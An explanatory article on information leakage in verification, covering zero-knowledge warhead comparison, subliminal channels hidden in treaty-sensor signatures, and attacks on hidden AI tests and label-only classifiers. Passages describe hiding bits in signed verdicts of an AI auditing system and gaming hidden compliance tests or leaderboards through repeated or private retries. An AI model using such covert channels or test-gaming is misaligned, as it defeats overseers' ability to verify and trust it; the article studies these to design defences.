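*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates that a cheating prover has a 19% chance of passing with ten objects and a β of 10%. The chance is the same whether one object is fake or all nine apart from the reference are. With nine fakes, the prover only needs the one genuine preload to land on the reference. A second round with a fresh random choice cuts the chance to 3.6%, and a third to 0.7%. But more rounds mean more false alarms. If a set of genuine warheads fails 5% of the time, it has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three rounds. The figure for β assumes that the inspectors choose an angle and a neutron energy that expose the fake.

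### Testing the method on metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and fired 14-million-electronvolt neutrons at them, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind. The team compared the reference arrangement with an identical one and with four fakes, repeating each measurement ten times to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They corrected the counts for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs.

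The identical arrangement gave readings that were flat apart from noise. Random variation alone would produce readings at least that uneven 47% of the time. Three of the fakes were obvious: one with the pattern reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube, and one with a steel cube missing. An identical object would have at most about a 3 in 10¹⁶ chance of giving such uneven readings. The fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. An identical object would give readings at least as uneven 1.3% of the time, so this fake would have passed if the parties had set the threshold for failure at 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated testing for differences this small.

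These results support the basic physics, but the team used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. In earlier computer simulations, the method could detect the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from a model object (Glaser and Goldston, 2015, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*).

### Fakes made of the wrong isotope

Fast neutrons reveal an object's shape well but are poor at distinguishing isotopes, so a careful cheat could replace weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable mixture in the same shape. To detect this, the Princeton group proposes adding a second beam of slower neutrons. In simulations, the second beam distinguished a sphere with 93.7% plutonium-239 from one with 81.2%.

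Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, used photons instead of neutrons. Each isotope absorbs photons at characteristic energies and then emits photons of its own. When a beam passes through a warhead, the isotopes inside remove some of the photons at those energies. The rest hit a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the prover. Shielded detectors measure only the photons coming from the foil. The height of each peak in the spectrum depends on both the warhead and the foil, so the foil hides the warhead's composition in the same way as the one in Kowitt and colleagues' neutron test.

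The team used plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic as the "genuine" warhead. Replacing all the uranium with lead changed the measurement by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and replacing half changed it by 4.6. A repeat measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam varied from day to day. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would have caught every fake and cleared the genuine object, but a threshold of five would have missed the half-lead fake. The measurements took about an hour per object. Real warheads are thicker, and the team estimates that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need 15 minutes to five hours for each view.

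Unlike the flat readings from bubble detectors, these spectra depend on the warhead's design even when the object is genuine. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not zero-knowledge. Inspectors might combine several peaks into a set of equations and solve for the amount of an isotope. Placing plates of the same materials, in secret thicknesses, in the beam would let inspectors calculate only an upper bound on that amount. The smooth background between the peaks may also contain information, and the team calls a thorough analysis of it a vital next step.

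The same laboratory at MIT also designed a neutron version. *For nuclear weapons reduction, a way to verify without revealing* (Chandler, 2018) describes how the prover would line up the warhead's plutonium core with a "reciprocal", an object with the opposite pattern of materials. A genuine core would produce an essentially blank image. As of 2018, the team had tested this only in simulations.

### What a failed test exposes

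The zero-knowledge guarantee protects only a prover who follows the protocol. If an object does not match its preload, the readings show where they differ. In the three-detector example, inspectors who see 1,100 at the middle detector learn that the fake lets through 100 more neutrons there than the genuine warhead. If they later find out what the fake was made of, they can calculate that it lets through 800, subtract 100 and recover the warhead's secret count of 700.

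Chandler presents this as a further disincentive to cheating, since a state that submits a dummy risks revealing the design it wants to protect. But the deterrent depends on how much the state values that secret, and it may care little about revealing an obsolete design. And if every object is fake, including the reference, the preloads contain no real design to reveal.

Honest mistakes can be just as revealing. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, reports the concerns of a panel of specialists, mostly from Sandia, which developed the rival TRIS device. If someone places a warhead slightly out of position, the edges of its parts show up in the image. If the neutron beam fails to start, the detectors contain only the preload, which reveals the entire secret image. Even a routine check that the equipment rejects fakes would expose part of the preload. With a working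 information barrier, any of these errors would produce a red light and reveal at most one bit.

Smaller errors can leak information gradually. Suppose the prover consistently makes the preloads 1% too large, so that detector 1 reads 1,006 on average. A single reading has a standard deviation of 32, which hides the excess, but the average of 400 readings is accurate to about 1.6, which makes the excess clear. Because each detector's excess is proportional to its preload, further readings would reveal the secret image. The 2016 experiment had preload errors of up to 2% from one approximation alone.

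Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the prover check the results before the inspectors see them. Someone would first photograph the detectors without developing the film. The prover would then examine the detectors in private and release them if they revealed nothing, and the inspectors could compare them with the film to check for tampering. However, a cheating prover could cancel every failed test and blame an accident. With two objects and even odds in each round, a cheat allowed three cancellations would get a flat result 94% of the time. The parties would need a strict limit on cancellations, and a prover who reached it through genuine accidents would have to reveal the readings or fail.

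As another remedy, Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. Inspectors would still see that some readings were wrong, but not where in the image they came from. The panel did not establish whether the spread of the counts could reveal something sensitive.

### Finding one genuine warhead

"You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). But knowing that is seriously difficult. The protocol can prove that all the objects are identical, but, as Marleau and colleagues note, they could all be empty containers. The panel's longer account, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), concludes that the method moves the problem of authenticating a warhead elsewhere.

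Picking the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles would provide good evidence, though not proof, that it is genuine, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. Inspectors would then have to track it from the missile to the test site and guard it between inspections, because the protocol needs it at every later test. A device such as TRIS, by contrast, needs only a stored fingerprint. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues ease the problem slightly by letting the prover make the preloads from other warheads, so that the reference stays under joint control.

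Vavrek and colleagues leave the question open and say that a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for warhead tracking records. These proofs could help show that a state's declarations are consistent, but records alone cannot show that a particular container holds a real warhead.

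### Measuring what an inspector learns

Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a common measure of leakage for comparing these methods. They object to relying on entropy because it measures how certain an inspector is, even when the inspector is wrong. Mutual information assumes that the inspector starts with correct beliefs, but an inspector with correct beliefs about a warhead's design would have no secret left to learn.

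Their measure is the amount by which a reading brings the inspector's beliefs closer to the truth. For a secret S and a verdict V, the average is

learning = I(S; V) + Σ p(v) × log₂(p(v)/q(v)).

Here p(v) is the true probability of each verdict, and q(v) is the probability the inspector gave it beforehand. Macdonald and Kemp call the first term, the mutual information, "natural learning". The second, "corrective learning", is larger when the inspector's expectations are further from the truth.

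Suppose 90% of a state's warheads contain more than 4 kilograms of plutonium, and a perfect test shows green for those and red for the rest. The natural learning is the entropy of the verdict, 0.47 bits. The total depends on what the inspector expected:

| Inspector's expected share of green lights | Natural learning (bits) | Corrective learning (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
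| 50% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 8.50 | 8.97 |

The last two totals exceed the usual one-bit limit for a pass-or-fail verdict because they include the correction of mistakes. After the test, all four inspectors know the same thing about the warhead, but those with less accurate expectations had more to correct. The total has no upper limit, and it would be infinite for an inspector who had thought a green light was impossible.

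The state can calculate the natural learning because it knows its own warheads and how the test works. It can only guess the corrective learning, which depends on what the inspector believes, but corrective learning is never negative. The natural learning is therefore a lower bound on what the inspector learns on average, although an individual reading may mislead the inspector. A state can use this bound to reject a method that leaks too much, but not to show that a method is safe. If a genuine warhead goes through the bubble-detector protocol without errors, both kinds of learning about its design are zero, because every design would produce the same flat readings.

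Macdonald and Kemp tested their new measure on 10,000 simulated warheads. Each had one secret property, whose value averaged 40 across the warheads with a standard deviation of 7, and the inspector estimated it from up to 100 noisy readings. The new measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's estimate, compared with 0.45 for entropy. They then added a secret random amount to each reading, much as a secret foil disguises a spectrum. The inspector's estimates settled on values wrong by 9.5 on average. Entropy still indicated steady learning, but the new measure fell in almost all cases.

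This second simulation also shows that the lower bound depends on the inspector understanding the measurement. An inspector with a wrong model of how the readings arise can gain less than the natural learning or even end up further from the truth.

The bound is least useful for a secret that all warheads of a type share, such as their average plutonium mass. The state knows this average exactly, so it has no uncertainty for a reading to reduce, and the natural learning is zero. Everything the inspector learns about the average is corrective, and the state can estimate it only by guessing what the inspector believed beforehand.

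## Treaty sensors whose signatures could carry hidden bits

Inspectors beside a warhead can see the light or count the bubbles themselves, but a sensor they leave behind has to send its result through equipment the prover controls. The prover could change "occupied" to "empty" on the way, so the verifier wants the sensor to sign its messages. In the 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that such a signature could carry hidden bits that revealed the secret the prover was trying to protect.

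### Ten bits to find a silo

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates the case to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, giant trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random, and observers could not tell whether a truck was loaded, so a surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000 silos, which seemed impractical.

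Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor package that detected whether a missile was present, signed the answer and sent it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. The Americans would shuffle the packages before installing them. The Soviets could then count the "occupied" reports but not match a report to a silo.

With 100 missiles in 1,000 silos, an honest report carries only 0.47 bits of information on average, none of it about location. But ten hidden bits could identify a single silo, because ten binary digits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough to give every silo its own number. Ten hidden bits from each of the 100 packages that reported a missile, 1,000 bits in all, would locate every missile in the field.

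The package stays in its silo when the missile leaves, so the Soviets would need to learn the package's location only once. From then on, they could tell from every honest report whether that silo was worth attacking, even if the United States moved the missiles again.

Simmons recalls in his history that his discovery at first allowed only a couple of bits to be sent covertly. At two bits a message, a package would need five messages to give its ten-bit address. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues also conclude in *The Newton Channel* that a few bits at a time could eventually have revealed a sensor's location. The package would first have had to find out where it was, since the Soviets who built it could not know which silo the Americans would choose.

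The United States never used the plan. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons blamed the cost, while *Nuclear Command and Control* attributes it to the cooling of relations after the 1980 election. ScienceBlogs also suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, another American missile, but none of this history affects the mathematics.

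### Messages that the host can read but not forge

The conflict between signing a message and limiting its content first arose over a ban on nuclear tests. Each side would bury seismometers on the other's territory, in steel tubes surrounded by concrete, and the seismometers would send about 100 million bits a day. The verifier wanted to be sure that the host had not altered the data, and the host insisted on reading everything the sensors sent to be sure they were not also spying.

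Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls the solution authentication without secrecy. In his example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. The verifier accepts the result only if its decryption ends in 16 zeros. A host that sends a made-up encrypted message has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing this test.

The host needs a decryption key to read the messages. In an ordinary cipher system the same key also encrypts, so the host could use it to forge messages. The verifier can therefore release each key only after the message has gone, and the host has to let every message out unread. A two-key system avoids this by keeping the encryption key secret and giving the host a separate decryption key in advance. The host can then read each message before forwarding it, but cannot produce a valid one.

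A host who checks that the cipher decrypts to the expected message can still miss a hidden bit, because two different ciphers might decrypt to the same message. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key works for both. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1, and the host sees the correct message either way. The verifier reads the bit by decrypting the cipher, encrypting the message again with each key, and seeing which result matches the cipher that arrived.

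Simmons called this a subliminal channel and compared its users to two prisoners who exchange messages in full view of a warden. In this version, hiding one bit doubles the number of valid ciphers, which doubles a forger's chance of success to 1 in 32,768. In general, hiding l bits this way reduces protection against forgery from r bits to r − l.

### Hiding a number in a signature

Digital signatures offered much more room, and without weakening the protection against forgery. Simmons demonstrated this with two schemes, one of which J. M. Pollard broke within a week of the presentation. The other is ElGamal, in which the signer has to pick a new random number for every signature. The public values are a prime p and a base g. The signer has a secret key x and publishes y = gˣ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a message M, the signer picks a number k and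 calculates

r = gᵏ mod p

s = (M − x × r) / k mod (p − 1).

Dividing by k here means multiplying by the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone can check it by confirming that yʳ × rˢ and gᴹ leave the same remainder when divided by p.

Take p = 23, g = 5 and x = 6, which gives y = 8, and let M = 1 stand for "occupied". The same message then has several valid signatures:

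| Number the signer picks (k) | Signature (r, s) |
|---|---|
| 3 | (10, 17) |
| 5 | (20, 7) |
| 7 | (17, 17) |

All of them pass the public check. But a verifier who knows the secret key can rearrange the second equation and recover the number:

k = (M − x × r) / s mod (p − 1).

For the signature (10, 17), this gives 3. So the signer can use k as the hidden message instead of picking it at random. In this example, k must share no factor with 22, which leaves ten possible values, so the choice of k can carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The host could find k here by trying every value, but this would not be feasible with a prime hundreds of digits long. If the signer encrypts the hidden message first, k looks random even to someone who finds it.

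Simmons counts the bits in the entire signed message. If p is about l bits long, M, r and s together take up about 3l bits. The open message uses l of these, and protection against forgery uses another l. The remaining l bits can carry a hidden message as long as the open one. By 1998, he estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature, enough for about twenty silo addresses.

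This large channel requires the verifier to know the sensor's signing key. A verifier with that key could also forge an "occupied" report and accuse the host of cheating. For the seismic sensors, designers therefore wanted the package to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. If the key stays inside, the verifier cannot recover k.

A rigged sensor can still leak bits without sharing its key. It tries one k after another until certain digits of r match the hidden message. Anderson and colleagues estimate that ten bits would take about a thousand tries, which a computer can do easily. Each further bit doubles the work, so 40 bits would take about a trillion tries. This smaller channel could leak a silo's address in a single message, but not a long document.

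The public numbers can open another channel. Anderson and colleagues found that for some choices of p, anyone can recover part of k without the signing key. The original specification of the US Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) contained a prime that would have opened a channel of about 352 bits if used for ElGamal signatures. DSA avoids this weakness by restricting the calculation to a smaller set of numbers, but the signer still chooses k. A host therefore has to check the public numbers as well as the signing program.

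### Removing the signer's choice

The US National Security Agency, which was helping to develop the silo plan, accepted that Simmons's attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice, according to ScienceBlogs. Later work found several ways to prevent it, but each has drawbacks.

Having both sides sign each message does not remove hidden bits. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposes chaining two or more authentication systems, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge data undetected unless all the parties collude, and an outside arbiter can check the result. In the silo plan, Soviet equipment would have signed each message before American equipment did, but the American signature would have left the Soviet one intact, including any hidden bits. *Subliminal-Free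 Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) reported that subliminal channels had so far kept the problem of authentication without secrecy unsolved.

The simplest remedy is a deterministic signature. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, in which the message and the key determine the signature, so the signer has no choice. This remedy assumes that each message has only one valid signature, and the host needs evidence of that because one of Simmons's early channels depended on a public number with three secret prime factors. Desmedt's protocols require a zero-knowledge proof that the number is a product of two primes of the agreed form. A deterministic signature also makes replay easier. If "empty" always has the same signature, the host can record it once and send it again after a missile arrives. Each message therefore needs a date or serial number, which the host must be able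 to predict so that the sensor can't hide bits there.

With an ordinary one-key cipher, the host can recompute the encrypted message after the verifier releases the key. A given message and key produce only one correct ciphertext, so a discrepancy would expose tampering. The parties would have to commit to the order of the keys in advance, or the choice of key could carry information. The larger drawback is that the host discovers a leak only after it has happened, too late to protect a secret such as the location of a silo.

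A signature scheme that needs randomness can take it from both parties. In Desmedt's version, the sensor picks a random number and sends the host a commitment to it, and the host replies with its own random number. The sensor multiplies the two, uses the product in its signature, and reveals its original number so that the host can check the result. The sensor can't choose the product to encode a hidden message, because it commits before it sees the host's number. The host can't control the product either, because the commitment conceals the sensor's number.

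This assumes that the commitment is secure and that the host's number is random. It also requires the host and the sensor to exchange messages for every signature. It does not work for ElGamal in this simple form, because anyone who learns k can calculate the signing key. Desmedt uses a different scheme, in which the host can safely see the random number. A valid signature in that scheme stays valid with its sign reversed, which would give the sensor one free bit, so the host chooses the sign.

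The host can also re-randomise the message as it passes through. Desmedt calls a host that does this an "active warden". The sensor first sends its message, and then has to convince the verifier that the message is genuine:

1. The sensor picks a number, calculates a value from it, and sends the value to the host.
2. The host does the same calculation with a random number of its own, multiplies the two values, and forwards the product.
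3. The verifier sends back a question in the form of random bits.
4. The sensor calculates an answer from its number, its secret key, the message and the question.
5. The host checks the answer, multiplies it by its own random number, and forwards it.

The verifier's check still works because the host altered the value and the answer in matching ways. The host's random factor makes every possible product equally likely, whatever number the sensor chose, so it removes any pattern in that number. The parties repeat these steps several times so that a forger is unlikely to pass by luck. The verifier could also hide instructions to the sensor in its questions, so the host scrambles the questions with random bits it has committed to.

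Desmedt suggests that the protocol could be about as fast as RSA with some optimisation. But all three parties have to be connected while it runs, and the result convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, so it would not give an arbiter the lasting evidence Simmons wanted. Desmedt's alternative with jointly chosen randomness produces a lasting signature, but he considers it less practical.

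These measures don't stop every leak. The sensor can choose its public key to contain a message, but only once per key. It can stop partway through the protocol, which sends one bit, but the host notices. It can also vary the timing of its transmissions, which Desmedt leaves to a separate method for analogue signals.

Spot checks avoid remote signatures. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that a later missile treaty let the Soviets name, say, 20 silos, which the Americans would then uncover for a satellite to photograph. In the field of 1,000 silos, a sample of 20 would contain about two missiles if the Americans had kept to 100, and about four if they had 200. A sample could easily contain two or four missiles by chance in either case, so the Soviets would need larger or repeated samples, each revealing the contents of more silos.

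### Counting the bits in a signed verdict

The ceiling on leakage from a pass-or-fail verdict is one bit only if there are exactly two possible transmissions. If the signer can choose among N valid signatures for each verdict, there are 2 × N, and the ceiling becomes

log₂(2 × N) = 1 + log₂(N) bits.

In the small ElGamal example, N is 10, so a signed one-bit verdict can carry about 4.3 bits. If an AI auditing system releases 40 pass-or-fail verdicts and each signature can hide ten bits, the signed verdicts can carry up to 440 bits. A leakage budget that counts only the verdicts would include only 40.

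The ceiling depends on the number of different valid messages the signer could have sent, not the length of the signature. Any variation in dates, serial numbers and formatting counts towards that number. A deterministic signature adds nothing to the ceiling, even if it is thousands of bits long, because a verifier who knows the verdict and the key already knows what the signature must be.

Hidden bits are useful only if the signing device has access to the prover's secrets and someone outside knows how to read the bits. The danger is therefore greatest when the verifier supplies the device, as in the silo plan.

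## Hidden tests and classifiers that return only short answers

Nobody has carried out warhead inspections or the silo plan often enough to measure what an adversary could learn from the results. But machine learning researchers can attack their own systems millions of times, and some of these systems return little more than a verdict, such as a score on a hidden test or a classifier's label of "dog" or "car".

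If a verifier keeps its tests of an AI system secret, a prover who can submit one model after another might learn the tests from the verdicts.

### How random guesses can beat a hidden test

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, gives participants test examples but withholds the correct answers, known as labels. Participants submit their own labels, and a public leaderboard shows how well these match some of the hidden ones. The final ranking uses the rest.

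Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed a way to climb the public leaderboard without solving the task. A participant submits many lists of random labels and keeps those that get at least half right. In the final submission, each example gets the label that most of the kept lists gave it. Suppose there are six examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and the participant tries four random lists:

| | Labels | Correct |
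|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | |
| List A (kept) | 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 4 |
| List B (kept) | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 4 |
| List C (kept) | 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 4 |
| List D (dropped) | 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 2 |
| Majority of A, B and C | 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 5 |

The kept lists are right more often than wrong, and their errors mostly fall on different examples, so two correct lists can outvote a wrong one. Three lists with four correct labels each would average 74% when combined, compared with 67% alone, so the 83% here is slightly lucky. The participant still doesn't know how to solve the task and would do no better than a coin toss on new examples.

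The attack's advantage over chance grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of random lists and n the number of hidden labels. By a rough calculation, 1,000 lists would raise the score on 4,000 hidden labels from 50% to about 61%. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition in which 4,000 of 12,000 labels counted towards the public leaderboard, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The final list scored much better than chance on those labels, but got only about half of the other 8,000 right.

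Rounding the scores does not prevent this. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is precise enough for a participant to change one label at a time and see whether the score rises or falls by 1/4,000. Rounding to the nearest 1.6 percentage points would hide these changes, but the random-list attack would still work because it only uses whether each list got at least half the labels right. A pass-or-fail verdict with a pass mark of 50% would therefore be enough. With a pass mark of 90%, random lists would all fail and reveal almost nothing, but a participant whose model already scored close to 90% could make random changes to its answers and see which versions passed.

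### Two ways to protect a hidden test

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With high probability, the reported score differs from the true accuracy of the participant's best submission by at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Because k appears only inside a logarithm, going from 100 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by about 6% with 4,000 hidden labels. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase would roughly triple the gain from the random-list attack. No method can bring the worst-case error below a constant times √(log k / n), so the Ladder is not far from the best possible.

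The proof counts the possible histories of answers, as one can for inspections that stop at the first fail. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin η only about 1/η times, so most answers repeat the previous one. A history of k answers therefore fits in (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. With a margin of 5 percentage points, 1,000 answers can reveal at most about 360 bits, whereas 1,000 exact scores on 4,000 labels could reveal up to 12,000.

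A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin by a statistical test. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed. That is reassuring for honest participants, but the competition didn't test whether the Ladder resists an attack, because its participants had done little overfitting (fitting the hidden labels instead of the task). The evidence for resistance comes from the simulation, where the Ladder's scores stayed about as accurate as chance variation allowed.

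The Ladder's limit applies to each account separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A prover who submitted models through ten subsidiaries would pose the same problem.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a different defence, the reusable holdout, for researchers who check their findings against data they have set aside. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares the average result on the researcher's own data with the average on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the researcher's own figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added. After it has done this a set number of times,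 it stops answering.

The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the answers. With a budget B, a noise rate σ and n hidden records, changing one record can alter the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most

e^(2B/(σn)).

For 4,000 records, a budget of 10 and a noise rate of 0.05, this factor is about 1.11, so the answers would be almost equally likely whatever a single record contained. But *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set.

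Noise is harder to use in a compliance test because it would sometimes turn an honest prover's pass into a fail. A device that generates its own noise could also hide a message in it, just as a treaty sensor can hide one in the random number used to produce its signature, so the parties would have to generate the noise jointly.

### Private retries on AI leaderboards

A participant can also gain from repeated testing by picking the luckiest result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of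 their comparisons.

The companies may also have learned what Arena's users like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the 2025 investigation found Arena showed users proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the proprietary models, which gave their owners more data. The investigators concluded that models were overfitting to Arena rather than improving generally. Picking the luckiest version and training on users' preferences both raise a score, and a public ranking alone cannot show how much each contributed.

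A prover could exploit private retries in the same way. If a forbidden model has a 5% chance of passing a noisy compliance test, there is a 64% chance that it will pass at least once in 20 independent attempts. The verifier would have to record every attempt, including those the prover cancels, or require the prover to commit to one model before testing begins.

### What labels reveal about training data

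A classifier's owner may have to protect both the training data and the network itself. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer.

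Earlier attacks relied on the model's confidence scores, which tend to be higher for records it has seen. Hiding these scores and returning only labels looks like an obvious defence. But an attacker can ask for the label of a record and guess that it was in the training data if the label is correct. When half of the candidate records come from the training data, this guess is right with a probability of

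1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

A model that classifies 95% of its training data correctly but only 65% of new data would give the attacker 65% accuracy from one question per record.

Further questions reveal more, because a model's labels for its training records tend to survive small changes to those records. Choquette-Choo and colleagues asked for labels of slightly altered copies and used the results as a substitute for the missing confidence scores. They tested neural networks trained on six sets of data, among others, with these results:

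| Training data | One question per record | Best label-only attack | Attack with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 83.5% | 89.2% | 88.1% |
| Places people visited | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| Shopping histories | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Hospital records | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |

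For a model trained on 2,500 photographs, the label-only attack needed about 2,500 questions per photograph to match the attack that uses confidence scores. With fewer than 100 questions per photograph, it still beat the one-question guess by 4 percentage points. A defence called MemGuard, which disguises the confidence scores, made the attack that uses them no better than chance but had no effect on the label-only attacks.

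These models were small and had partly memorised their training data, and the attacks became less accurate as the training sets grew. The even split between members and non-members also makes the attacks look more reliable than they would be if members were rare. The attacks caught nearly all members, so most errors were false alarms. At 89.2% accuracy, about a fifth of non-members would be flagged. If only one candidate in a hundred had been in the training data, about 95% of the flags would be wrong. *OSLO* (2024) similarly criticises label-only attacks for usually needing many questions and catching few members when the attacker can tolerate only a few false alarms.

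The most effective defences changed how the model was trained rather than the answers it returned. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each record on the model, and strong penalties on large weights both reduced the leak but made the models less accurate. Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced this loss of accuracy.

### Recovering a network from its labels

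Labels can also reveal a network's weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024; presented at Eurocrypt 2025) describes an attack on networks in which each neuron adds up weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In such a network, the boundary between inputs labelled "dog" and inputs labelled "car" consists of flat pieces. It bends where a neuron switches between zero and a positive output, and the position and angle of each bend depend on the weights. An attacker who traces enough bends can calculate the weights one layer at a time.

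The target network had 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, and it classified 52% of small test photographs correctly. The best earlier label-only attack had worked only on networks with up to four neurons. The team, which included the cryptographer Adi Shamir, recovered the parameters, usually to 18 or more bits of precision. The two main stages took about 16 and 8.5 hours on a 256-core computer.

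But the team tested the steps separately rather than stealing a network using labels alone. To save time, it computed the slopes of the boundary from the network itself and assumed that it had already recovered each earlier layer perfectly. It also left out the weeks it would have taken to match the bends to neurons. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made that matching several orders of magnitude faster.

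Recovering a network's weights also gets harder as the network gets deeper. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks and found neurons that almost never switched off. The number of questions needed to see such a neuron switch grew exponentially with depth, and missing even one neuron could spoil the recovery of later layers. They partly overcame this by inferring the missing weights from the next layer.

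The first complete attack on trained networks of this kind using only labels came in September 2026. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, attacked four networks trained on images of digits or clothing, each with 16 neurons per hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Questions | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
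| 4 | 13,546 | about 5 billion | 98.5% and 100% |
| 6 | 14,090 | about 106 billion | 99.7% and 99.9% |

The agreement figures measure how often the copy and the original gave the same label for 100,000 random inputs, not real images. At one question a second, even the smaller attack would take nearly 170 years. It also assumed that the attacker knew the network's layout, could submit any input and rely on very precise arithmetic. Large language models have a different structure and many millions of times more parameters, so these results do not show that anyone could copy one this way.

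### Who chooses the questions

The attackers in these experiments could ask almost anything, and usually as often as they liked. A treaty verifier might get a few dozen verdicts on questions that both sides have agreed. None of the experiments tested such conditions, but the way each attack works suggests which restrictions would stop it:

| Restriction | Fitting a hidden test | Membership inference | Network extraction |
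|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree on the questions | Does not apply, since the test is secret | Stops it if no sensitive record is among them | Stops it |
| At most 40 questions | Limits the gain to about 2 percentage points on 4,000 labels | Still allows one-question guesses about 40 records | Stops it |
| Coarser answers | Little help if scores are near the pass mark | Little help, since labels are already coarse | Little help |
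| One pooled verdict on many records | Little help, since a score is already pooled | Stops it if the verifier cannot vary the pool | Stops it on the same condition |

The condition about pools matters because two pools may differ by only one record. If one passes and the other fails, the verifier learns something about that record. The surest way to protect a hidden test is to use new questions each time, because old verdicts then reveal nothing about the next test. But good questions are expensive, and the verifier has to show that the new ones are as difficult as the old ones.

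An attacker who cannot choose the inputs faces a serious obstacle to extracting a model. Carlini and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest, who showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a network of three simple neurons could have produced a fixed set of outputs from given inputs. This means nobody knows an efficient method for every case. The result covers the hardest cases, and an attacker might still be able to train an imperfect copy from a fixed set of answers.

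Even if the verifier chooses its questions in advance, the prover has to understand what each one would reveal before agreeing to them. In Blum and Hardt's attack, the participant can pick every random list before seeing any scores. A verifier could likewise plan a fixed series of questions that reveals a secret number digit by digit.

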